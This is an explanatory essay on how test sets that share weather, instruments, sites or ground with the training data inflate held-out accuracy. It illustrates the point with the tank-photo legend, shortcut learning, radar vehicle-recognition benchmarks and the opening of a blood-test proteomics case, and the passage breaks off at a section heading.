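# When held-out accuracy overstates generalisation: test sets that share weather, equipment or place with the training data

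## What a held-out test set measures

Machine learning produces prediction rules from examples. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input (a photograph, a blood sample, a paragraph of text) with a label, the answer the rule should give. During training, a program adjusts a model until its answers agree with most of the labels. Agreement on those examples proves little by itself, because a flexible enough model can memorise the answers without learning anything that applies to new cases. Developers therefore keep some examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and use them only to measure performance. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the split between training and test data as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

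Accuracy on a held-out test set is the standard estimate of generalisation, meaning performance on examples the model was not trained on. This estimate can be far too high when the training and test data come from the same days, instruments, hospitals or camera positions. A model can then score well by recognising the day or the instrument, and the problem goes unnoticed until the model is used under different conditions.

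### How developers split and score

Developers usually get a test set by randomly splitting one collection, with, say, four fifths for training and one fifth for testing. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains that records are often stored in some order, such as alphabetical, so splitting the list without shuffling would put different kinds of record in the two parts. Seldin makes an exception for product reviews sorted by date, where a developer may prefer to train on the earlier reviews and test on the later ones to see how accuracy changes over time, which shuffling would hide.

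Developers who want to choose among several models need a third part of the data, the validation set, to compare them. Seldin points out that calling data a test set does not make the scores on it unbiased. Once somebody has picked a model because it did best on the test set, its test score is biased, and an unbiased estimate needs fresh data.

Developers use cross-validation when data are scarce. They split the collection into K parts, called folds, train K times with a different fold left out each time, and average the K scores. Seldin calls the standard procedure a heuristic without theoretical guarantees, though it works fairly well in practice. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, adds that the folds are not independent experiments, because their training sets overlap. If all the scans come from one hospital, so does every fold, and five scores that agree closely may look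 like replication even though the hospital was the same each time.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Many models output a score instead of a yes or no. For these models, researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Researchers can calculate it without choosing a cut-off between "yes" and "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. At 0.9, a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one nine times in ten.

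### The held-out guarantee

Suppose the model is finished, and n test examples remain that played no part in making it. Each comes out right or wrong, so measuring accuracy is like estimating the bias of a coin from n flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, puts a ceiling of 2·exp(−2nε²) on the chance that the average misses its expected value by ε or more. Set that ceiling equal to d and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − d,

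|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

For 1,000 test examples and d = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of test examples halves it.

The formula does not depend on the model. It holds for a rule of thumb and for a network with billions of parameters, provided the test examples had no influence on either. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the result as a theorem that requires the test examples to be drawn independently from one distribution and to be independent of the training set. If a developer mildly breaks this condition by comparing M models on the same test set and keeping the best, ln(2/d) becomes ln(2M/d). With 100 models, the margin grows from 4.3 points to 6.4.

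According to Seldin, all such results assume that the sampled examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new examples come from that same distribution. Without these assumptions, the results are not valid. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. So "true accuracy" in the formula means the accuracy the model would reach on endless further examples from the distribution that the developer sampled. A bigger test set estimates that accuracy more precisely, but does not bring it closer to the model's accuracy somewhere else.

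### Adding the collection condition

It helps to write the circumstances of collection into the distribution. Let x be the input, y the label, and c the collection condition: the weather, day, instrument, site, operator, camera position or writer behind an example. Then the distribution of the data factors as

P(c, y, x) = P(c) · P(y|c) · P(x|y, c)

P(c) is how often each condition occurs. P(y|c) is how common each answer is under a given condition, and if P(y|c) differs between conditions, the data contain a condition-label link. P(x|y, c) describes what the inputs look like for a given answer and condition. A model can detect the condition through this last factor, because a cloudy day leaves a grey sky in the picture and a scanner leaves its own texture in the scan.

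A random split gives every example the same chance of landing in the test set, whatever its condition c and label y, so the training and test sets have, on average, the same P(c) and P(y|c). A model that learns to use the condition to predict the label therefore benefits from it during testing too. P(c) and P(y|c) may be different where the model is used.

A collection of children's chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia shows how large the effect can be. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports a classifier trained only on file properties (image dimensions, file size, colour mode and compression settings), without the images themselves. This is a condition-only baseline, a model given only the collection condition to measure how much of a score that condition can produce. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) was 0.992 under five-fold cross-validation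 inside the training pool, but 0.496, no better than chance, on the separate official test split that the dataset's makers supplied. Anyone who pooled the two parts and split them again at random could have put the same file signatures in both the training and test sets, so that the shortcut worked on the test set too.

### A thousand photographs

In a hypothetical example, a team takes 500 photographs that contain a certain object, most of them on cloudy days, and 500 that do not, most of them on sunny days.

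| | Cloudy | Sunny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Object absent | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The rule "cloudy means object" is right on the 475 cloudy photographs with the object and the 475 sunny ones without it, or 950 of the 1,000. The team randomly splits the photographs into 800 for training and 200 for testing. The test set has about 95 cloudy photographs with the object, 95 sunny ones without it, five sunny ones with it, and five cloudy ones without it. The rule therefore gets about 190 of the 200 right, or 95%.

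With 200 test examples, the Hoeffding formula gives a margin of 9.6 points either side of the measured 95% accuracy. This is wider than necessary because the formula allows for the worst possible variance, and Gorriz notes that a bound that takes the variance into account can be tighter when the variance is small. The ordinary normal approximation gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 3 points, so the interval is roughly 92 to 98%. Both intervals are correct for further photographs in which weather and object are linked in the same way. Where there is no such link, and half the photographs with the object and half of those without it are cloudy, the weather rule scores 50%. Testing on 20,000 photographs from the same collection would have narrowed the interval to about 94.7 to 95.3% without revealing this failure. Using AUC instead of accuracy would not reveal it either,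 since the rule's AUC is also 0.95 in the collection and 0.5 where the link is absent.

Suppose a second rule uses the outline of the object and is right 80% of the time in any weather and any place. It gets about 160 of the 200 held-out photographs right, with an interval of roughly 74 to 86%. A team that compares the two rules on its test set will pick the weather rule, because it scores higher and the intervals do not overlap. In use, the outline rule would have been right 80% of the time and the weather rule 50%.

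Training also favours the weather rule, because it makes about 40 mistakes on the 800 training photographs while the outline rule makes about 160. Combining the two cues does no better if they go wrong independently of each other. A cloudy sky multiplies the odds that the object is present by 0.95/0.05 = 19, while an outline cue that signals "absent" divides them by 0.80/0.20 = 4. Starting from even odds, the object is still present with odds of 19 to 4, or about 83%. So whenever the two cues disagree, the most accurate rule for this collection follows the sky. It scores 95% on the held-out photographs but 50% where the weather carries no information, even though the better cue was in the training data. The learning procedure found the best rule for the photographs it had, so this result does not come from a flaw in the procedure.

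By the same sum, the outline outweighs the weather once the weather matches the object in fewer than 80% of the photographs. Real networks do not follow this threshold exactly, but they show the same tendency. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained models on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans while varying how closely an irrelevant attribute, such as pen-stroke thickness, matched the label. How much the models relied on the attribute depended on how strong the match was in training. Müller and Berens describe the problem with a two-by-two table of label against attribute, much like the one above, whose pattern reverses at test time. A full reversal would cut the weather rule's accuracy from 95% to 5%.

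### Shortcut learning

The weather rule is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the collected data but not where the model will be used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which argued that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks were one problem. They acknowledged that the problem already had names in different fields, including dataset bias, covariate shift, the Clever Hans effect and the "tank legend", an old story about a network that supposedly learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. They also described it in animals. In one experiment, rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, despite their poor colour vision, were using the smell of the paint.

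Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned, and nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended one.

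In the photograph arithmetic, the network favoured the shortcut because it was more accurate, but with the stars and moons, the network learned to use position even though shape would have worked just as well. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to ease of learning, which depends on the network's architecture, its training data, the error measure that training minimises, and the procedure that minimises it. They note that the most common error measure for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Common training procedures also favour simple functions. A different architecture can prevent a particular shortcut. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used position in this way. Collecting more of the same data is a poor remedy because systematic biases persist in very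 large datasets.

### Unrepresentative and dependent test sets

Two different faults, often confused, can make a held-out score too high. A test set is unrepresentative when it does not match the conditions of intended use, either because it covers the wrong conditions or because it contains a link between condition and label that will be absent in use. It lacks independence when its examples share something with particular training examples, such as a patient, site or day.

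Either fault can occur without the other. If the team had taken each of its 1,000 pictures on a different day and at a different place, the test photographs would be fully independent of the training photographs. The 95% would still be misleading, because the collection would have a link between weather and object that doesn't exist in the world.

Suppose instead that the pictures come from 50 sites, with 20 pictures from each. The object is present in every picture from 25 of the sites and absent from all the others, and its presence is unrelated to the weather. The team will use the model at new sites of the same general kind, so the collection represents the intended use well. But a random split puts about 16 of each site's pictures in the training set and four in the test set. A model that memorises what each site looks like and whether the object was there can score close to 100% on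 the test set but about 50% at new sites.

A grouped split, which puts all examples from one condition in either the training set or the test set, can reveal that a model has memorised sites, but not that it predicts the object from cloudy weather. If the team holds out whole days instead of single pictures, 95% of the photographs from the held-out cloudy days still show the object, so a model that uses the weather rule still scores well.

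Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, list the two faults as separate types of "leakage", their term for a false relationship between inputs and answers created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Across 17 scientific fields, they found reports of such errors affecting 329 papers. They make a sensible exception for dependence when the claim concerns data with the same ties to the training data. For example, a team that will only photograph its original 50 sites can split its pictures at random, and the guarantee above holds for new pictures taken there.

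When the test set no longer shares sources with the training data, measured accuracy can fall by about one percentage point or by more than ten. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) classified images of single cells cut from cervical smears, first splitting the data by cell and then by the larger image each cell came from. Accuracy fell from 97.14% to 96.18% on one benchmark, and from 90.48% to 78.40% on another, where each slide supplied about 29 cells of mixed classes. The control for the second result kept the amount of training data constant but not the mix of slides, so the paper describes the drop as consistent with an effect of shared slides, not proof of one. *ReLaG* (2026) compares a random split directly with later use, which few studies can do. In predicting a property of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, the correlation between predicted and actual values was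 0.86 under a random split and 0.74 on a separate dataset that represented production use. A close relative of 98.4% of the test peptides was in the training set. Splits that accounted for these relationships gave test scores close to the production score.

A shared event can also tie test data to training data. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tried to predict which lines of a program its developers would soon delete. An early model reached an AUC of 0.92, which the researchers did not believe. Programmers add and remove lines in batches, and the 100 largest deletions accounted for 44% of the lines from one half-year that disappeared within a year. Splitting the data by file spread each batch across the training and test sets. Concordance, a measure related to AUC for predictions of how long something lasts, was 0.83 when the researchers split by file, about 0.75 when they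 kept each batch of added lines together, and 0.72 when they trained on earlier data and tested on later data.

Real collections often have both faults at once. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats removing them as two separate jobs. In one case it describes, balancing the topics in a set of website homepages removed the link between topic and label, but examples from the same saved snapshot still fell on both sides of the split. Sometimes the existing data cannot be repaired. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) describes a set of plant photographs in which 4 of the 25 classes each come from a single date. Holding out one of those dates removes its class from training, but leaving it in lets a model recognise the day. Only more photographs, taken on other days, could separate the plant's condition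 from the date.

### Three problems that look similar

Overfitting means that a model has learned accidents of its training examples, such as the noise in one particular picture. These accidents do not recur in the test set, so the held-out score drops and the developer sees the problem. Held-out testing exists to catch overfitting, but it misses shortcuts because the features they rely on do recur in the test set. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction, calling a rule overfitted if it fails on test data from the same source as the training data, and a shortcut if it succeeds there but fails on data from a different source.

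Duplicated records, where the same example appears in both the training and test sets, are the extreme case of dependence and the easiest fault to find and remove. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular collection of brain scans in which 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing all 460 raised the balanced accuracy of nine kinds of network by less than one point on average. But a classifier that read only file properties scored 0.959 at telling scans with a tumour from scans without one, because the two kinds had come from different sources. A developer who saw a steady score after removing the duplicates could wrongly have concluded that the benchmark was sound.

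The last of the three is a change in how common the positive class is. Suppose the object appears in 50% of photographs in the collection but only 10% in use, and the weather still goes with it as before. The rule "cloudy means object" is still right on 95% of photographs with the object and 95% of those without it, so its AUC stays at 0.95. But the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 95% to about 68%, because more of the photographs now lack the object and can set off a false alarm. If the team knows the new frequency, it can adjust the cut-off of a model that outputs scores. If the link between weather and object disappears instead, the AUC drops to 0.5, and changing the cut-off can't restore it. The two problems overlap when the positive class is common at one site in the collection and rare at another. That difference links a condition, the site, to the label, and a model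 that can tell the sites apart can use the link to raise its held-out score.

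## Tank photographs and radar images of vehicles

The rule "cloudy means object" comes from a story that AI researchers have told since at least the early 1990s. An army trains a neural network to find tanks among trees. The network does well on held-out photographs but fails on new ones, because the original photographs of tanks and of empty woods were taken in different weather. The story is probably untrue, but researchers have measured a very similar effect in radar images of vehicles.

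### The story and its versions

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, gave one of the first printed versions of the tank story, set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s. In their version, the army photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The trained network could also sort held-out pictures from both sets. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely. The original pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

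Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the tank story to make a philosophical point. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say that it failed to generalise, or equally that its definition of "the same type" had differed from ours all along and the new pictures revealed the difference. They called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it that year in *What Computers Still Can't Do* without calling it one.

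Gwern's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the story, which differ in almost every detail. In many later versions, the tanks were photographed on cloudy days instead of sunny ones. In Blay Whitby's, the photographer took the tanks in the morning and the empty range in the afternoon, and the network relied on the angle of the shadows. Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. In other versions, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cut-outs. The date ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War.

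The story's lesson also depends on the version. As Gwern points out, in some versions the network already fails on the held-out photographs, which would be ordinary overfitting. The story illustrates a shared collection condition only if the network passes the held-out test and fails later.

No version of the tank story can be traced to a report, a laboratory or a named researcher who was there. Those that cite a source cite a recent retelling, often Dreyfus's. Gwern also shows how easily such a story can form. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would notice. By 2017, a writer was presenting the classifier's flaw as an accident.

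### Tank recognition in the 1960s

At least one real project built a network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that he had worked on it at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. The first layer consisted of small units that each processed one patch of the image, and these fed two further layers. The team estimated the weights statistically instead of adjusting them step by step. According to Kanal, the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. Kanal and N. C. Randall described the method in a 1964 paper, and Gwern found no mention of failure in that paper or in Kanal's recollections.

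Gwern also doubts that this network could have learned the weather. A 1962 report by the same team describes processing the photographs with a Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. A simple version adds up the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. Brightening every pixel by b adds 4b and subtracts 4b, so the result does not change. But the edges of shadows would remain, and shadows were the cue in the Dreyfus version. Gwern addresses this possibility better by observing that the photographs in the 1964 paper appear to have similar lighting and to have been taken from too low an altitude to show clouds.

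The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said at the meeting that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin does not mention anyone checking whether it had.

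Gwern supposes that Fredkin was listening to a talk on the Philco work. On this account, people repeated the objection until they took the possible flaw for an actual one, and no one corrected them because the project was by then secret. Dreyfus then established this version in print. Gwern's account is plausible, but Fredkin did not name the speaker, and "random net" is an odd description of a network whose weights came from statistical estimates. Other groups may have worked on the same problem. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a declassified report in the CIA's archive, lists a figure on "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments" among flow charts of a learning program.

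Gwern concludes that the failure probably never happened. That seems right, because no witness to it has emerged in decades of retelling, though an unrecorded failure in a classified project is hard to rule out. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still has an entry for the story, with Gwern's essay attached.

### How serious is dataset bias?

Gwern argues that people should stop telling the story, even as a parable, because dataset bias, the general name for faults of this kind, is real but less serious than the story suggests. Part of the argument is that developers now commonly standardise the brightness of images before training. They also brighten, darken, crop or flip training images at random, which is called data augmentation. Either step makes overall brightness a poor cue. Most image networks also start from pretraining, an earlier round of training on a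 large and varied collection such as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories. No simple trick works for so many categories at once, so the network can already detect edges and shapes when it starts a new task.

Developers can also draw heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. Gwern cites a 2017 demonstration in which covering the treads in a picture of a tank affected a standard image network's answer, while covering the sky hardly did.

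Gwern also argues that dataset bias in general does not often make deployed systems useless, because if it did, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need a fictional one. Developers can also turn a deployed system's errors into new training examples. Gwern worries more about systems that pursue a badly specified goal, a problem that better data would not fix.

Gwern cites Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) as evidence that models carry over from one collection to another. Torralba and Efros first trained a program to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, even though the makers of most of these collections had aimed for variety. Torralba and Efros then trained car classifiers on six collections and tested each classifier on all six. Gwern quotes the result for a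 classifier trained on ImageNet, which scored 57% on ImageNet and 36% on another collection, PASCAL.

These figures are average precision, though Gwern calls them accuracy. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. Each test had 50 pictures with a car and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5%. The ImageNet example supports Gwern's case better than it seems to, because a classifier trained on PASCAL itself scored only 35.2% on PASCAL's pictures. The pictures were therefore harder, and training on ImageNet instead did not lower the score on them.

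Other pairs did much worse. A classifier trained on the Caltech101 collection scored 96.9% on its own test pictures but 7.5% on SUN09, a collection of whole scenes. A classifier trained on SUN09 scored 28.2% there. Gwern is reassured that no score fell to near zero, but a random ranking would score close to 7.5%. On average, the car classifiers scored 53.4% on test pictures from the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on other collections. Torralba and Efros called their results "rather depressing". However, they used hand-designed image features, and Gwern cites later studies of deep networks in which the gap was small.

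One of the real cases on Gwern's list closely resembles the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, and his team photographed 54 classes of insect in vials of alcohol. Student workers photographed one box at a time, each holding a single class, and bubbles formed different patterns in the alcohol on different days. The classifier was surprisingly good, but a heat map showed that it relied on the bubbles, not the insects. The heat map exposed the problem, as Gwern would expect, but standardising the brightness would not have helped. Dietterich advised randomising the order of collection even if you don't know what you are controlling for.

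### Radar images with shared ground

In synthetic aperture radar, an aircraft sends out microwave pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes from successive positions into an image. This gives much finer detail than the antenna could achieve from one spot. The radar works at night and through cloud, so the weather in the tank story would hardly affect the image. The ground around a vehicle does affect it, because the ground also returns echoes.

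Researchers cut the radar image into small squares called chips, each containing one vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides a chip into three regions. The target is the vehicle, which appears as a cluster of bright points. The shadow is the dark area behind it that the radar beam cannot reach. The rest is clutter, the speckled return from the surrounding ground.

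For about thirty years, the main benchmark for recognising vehicles in radar images has been MSTAR, a US collection from the 1990s with ten types of vehicle. In the standard test, developers train on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15°. Recent networks get about 99% right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, report that more than half of studies still use MSTAR, and that most of its public images come from a single location. The test set therefore differs from the training set in viewing angle, but not in ground. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, adds that MSTAR's centred vehicles and limited clutter make the task artificially easy.

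Shared ground matters because it looks different around different types of vehicle. For each type, Li and colleagues compared the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the clutter. The ratio differed between types, and the pattern was nearly the same in the training and test sets. All the sites are flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the plants change the echoes. The collection details that might explain why the ground varies with vehicle type are not public.

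Li and colleagues also estimated how much each region contributed to a network's score for the correct type. They used Shapley values, which average the change in score when a region is restored to a blanked image, over every order in which the regions could be restored. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total contribution. Its share fell when they rescaled the clutter at random so that its relative brightness no longer correlated with vehicle type, but the larger networks still used its texture.

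### Removing the vehicle

A simpler check is the object-removed test, which blanks out the object and measures how accurately a model can still identify it from the rest of the image. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) ran this test on MSTAR and on ATRNet-STAR, a newer benchmark from Liu and colleagues. A drone imaged ATRNet-STAR's 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark partly because MSTAR's background was linked to vehicle type. ATRNet-STAR's basic test randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing.

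Shaya trained separate copies of ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, on different versions of the chips. The first copy received the full chip, the second received the chip with a square around the vehicle set to zero, and the third received only the inside of such a square. The square was the same size throughout each comparison, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, however, so the square's position might still have provided a clue. To check this, Shaya trained a fourth copy only on which pixels were blank.

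| Test | Full chip | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Position of blank only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | not needed | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out chips from two training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

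On MSTAR, the network identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time from a frame of ground 16 pixels wide around a blank square of 96 by 96 pixels. With a smaller blank of 64 by 64, accuracy was 74.9%, so the information must be spread through the clutter, not confined to the ground next to the vehicle. Even a small network trained from scratch scored 39.9% from a frame 8 pixels wide. These figures are averages over three training runs, which differed little. On ATRNet-STAR, the position of the blank gave an accuracy of only 5.2%, so it explains very little of the result on that dataset.

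The vehicle's shadow could explain more. With the radar beam angled down at 15°, a vehicle 1.5 metres high casts a shadow of 1.5/tan 15°, or about 5.6 metres. If each pixel covers 12 to 15 centimetres, the resolution of the images, the shadow is 37 to 47 pixels long. The edge of Shaya's 80-pixel square is only 40 pixels from the vehicle's centre, so the tip of the shadow can stick out. Shadows carry information about vehicle type. In an earlier MSTAR study that Shaya cites, a network scored 77.0% using shadows alone. But shadows should also help in new scenes, where the network without the vehicle scored only 6.9%. This suggests that it had mostly learned about the ground, although trees and buildings also hide some shadows in the new scenes.

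To reach the 75.6% accuracy that Shaya measured, the network must have recognised something more local than the benchmark's five scenes, probably the patch of ground where a vehicle stood. In the two training scenes of the table's third row, all 40 types appear on sandstone and 11 of them also on bare soil. If the types are equally common within each scene, a network that knew only the scene would be right about 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues say that they did not move the vehicles often, because of time and cost. A random split therefore puts chips of the same vehicle on the same patch in both the training and test sets, as it does with photographs from one cloudy day.

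These results don't prove that the network trained on full chips uses the background. The 63.3% came from a separate network trained without the vehicle, and it shows only that the background is enough for that level of accuracy. The vehicle alone is enough for 87.3%, so most chips contain two usable cues, and the test cannot show which one a network trained on both uses. Subtracting the vehicle-only score from the full-chip score doesn't answer this either. The difference on MSTAR is 0.6 points, which measures only what the background adds beyond the vehicle. The network may still use the background in the many cases where either cue would be enough. The difference can also be negative. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports better results from the central part of the chip than from the whole for two older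 networks trained on MSTAR.

To find out what a trained network uses, researchers have to change its inputs without retraining it. Shaya summarises two such experiments on MSTAR. In 2021, Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from the images given to a trained classifier, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they removed the vehicle (27%). Some of that fall may have come from the blanked areas, which were unlike anything in the training data. In 2023, Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter with different clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Schumacher and colleagues had already shown in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods owed their high MSTAR scores to ground shared by the training and test images. They warned against expecting the same results elsewhere, but MSTAR remained the standard benchmark for another twenty years.

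### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR also has a split grouped by scene, in which the ground does change between training and testing. Training uses the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and testing uses the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out chips from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. The copy given only the vehicle scored slightly lower on the training scenes, at 94.7%, but higher on the new ones, at 30.8%, and it was ahead in each of the three.

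This result is evidence that the network used the background, which the object-removed test could not provide. If the full-chip network had ignored the background, it should have been about as accurate on new scenes as the vehicle-only network, but its accuracy was 8 points lower. Shaya concludes that the background misled it, as a cloudy sky would mislead the weather rule. Bright, unfamiliar objects such as trees and walls may also have caused errors, even if the network had not linked any particular ground to a particular vehicle. The figures don't separate these two effects, but either would mean that the network's answers depended on the background.

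The background accounts for only part of the problem. The full-chip network lost 74 points when it moved to new scenes, and removing the background recovered only 8 of them. The vehicle-only network still lost 64 points. Part of the reason may be that its input included some ground, since the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the area of Shaya's 80-pixel square. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues describe buildings and trees that block the radar beam, and tall objects whose echoes fall on top of the vehicle's. These images would be hard to classify even for a network that had learned only what vehicles look like in the open.

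A developer who chose a model by its score on the random split would have missed the best one for new scenes. Of the ten networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the one that scored highest on the random split (96.4%) came fifth on the new scenes (19.5%). The network that scored highest on the new scenes (33.6%) came fifth on the random split (89.1%). It was also trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

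The overall winner, SARATR-X, was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, which might have taught it what vehicles look like on radar. Shaya compared it with ConvNeXt-Small, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs. On full chips, both scored 99.1% on MSTAR and were nearly level on the random split of ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 73.3% and 63.3% for ConvNeXt-Small. On new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% with full chips and 26.1% with only the vehicle.

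Shaya takes this to mean that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The results clearly show that it can get more out of the background when that is all it has. It is less clear that it also uses the background more when the vehicle is visible. On new scenes, SARATR-X gained 9.3 points when the background was removed and ConvNeXt-Small gained 8.0, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Shaya's suggested explanation, so far untested, is that SARATR-X learned during pretraining to fill in missing parts of radar images, most of which show terrain.

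Shaya's experiments had most of the safeguards on Gwern's list. They used pretrained networks, flipped and shifted the training images at random, and adjusted the contrast of each chip separately, but the networks still learned the shortcut. These safeguards work well against overall brightness, the cue in the tank story. However, the texture of the ground remains after any brightness adjustment, and a network that is good at detecting local patterns is well suited to detecting it.

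### Viewing angle

Some changes of condition lower accuracy much less than a change of scene does. When Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on one radar frequency band and tested it on another, it scored 88.4%, compared with 96.0% on the random split. But when they trained it on chips at a viewing angle of 15° and tested it on steeper angles, it scored 43.1%. The training sets for these tests were less than half the size of the one for the random split, so the changes of condition do not account for all of the drops.

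Shaya repeated the angle test with the data fixed at 230 chips per vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Covering more angles with the same number of chips did not help. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and replacing half of those chips with chips at 15° lowered accuracy to 63.9%.

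In a last experiment, Shaya deliberately linked angle to vehicle type in the training data. All 40 types had training chips at 15°, but only 30 also had chips at 60°. Shaya then tested the networks at 60° on the ten missing types, rotating the groups so that each type was missing once. Accuracy on the missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training chips at 60°. Adding correct examples of other vehicles lowered accuracy because, in the training data, chips that looked like 60° never showed a missing type. About 98% of the networks' wrong answers named one of the 30 types they had seen at 60°, compared with the 77% expected if errors were spread evenly over the other types. The same networks scored 68.6% at 60° on those 30 types, so a test set that left out the same types at 60° would have shown a large improvement.

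## A blood test for ovarian cancer and the order in which samples were run

Laboratory instruments drift, wear out and break down, so the same blood sample can give different readings on different days. If a laboratory measures all its patients' samples on one day and all its healthy volunteers' samples on another, the day of measurement predicts the diagnosis. Biologists use the term batch effects for differences that come from processing samples in separate groups. A dispute over batch effects began when Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) reported in *The Lancet* that a computer could detect ovarian cancer from a pattern of proteins in serum, the liquid part of clotted blood.

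More than 80% of patients with ovarian cancer are diagnosed at a late stage, when five-year survival is about 35%, compared with more than 90% at stage I. The usual blood marker, CA125, is abnormal in only 50 to 60% of stage I patients, so an accurate early test could save many lives.

### From serum to a spectrum

Petricoin and colleagues used a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass. A technician puts serum on a metal chip whose coating binds one class of proteins, then adds a chemical called the matrix, and the mixture dries into crystals. A laser hits the crystals in a vacuum. The matrix absorbs the energy, and proteins fly off the chip with an electric charge. An electric field pushes them down a tube, and a detector at the far end records how many arrive in each short time interval.

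Heavier molecules fly more slowly. A molecule of mass m that carries z units of charge e gains energy zeV from a voltage V. Setting this equal to ½mv² gives a flight time, over a tube of length L, of

t = L · √( m / (2zeV) )

The ratio m/z therefore grows with the square of the flight time. Laboratories calibrate the conversion from flight time to m/z by running proteins of known mass. The result for each woman is a spectrum, a list of 15,154 m/z values between 0 and about 20,000 with a signal intensity at each. Proteins should show up as peaks. At low m/z values, much of the signal comes from the matrix, and many laboratories discard that part of the spectrum as noise.

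### How the program chose its features

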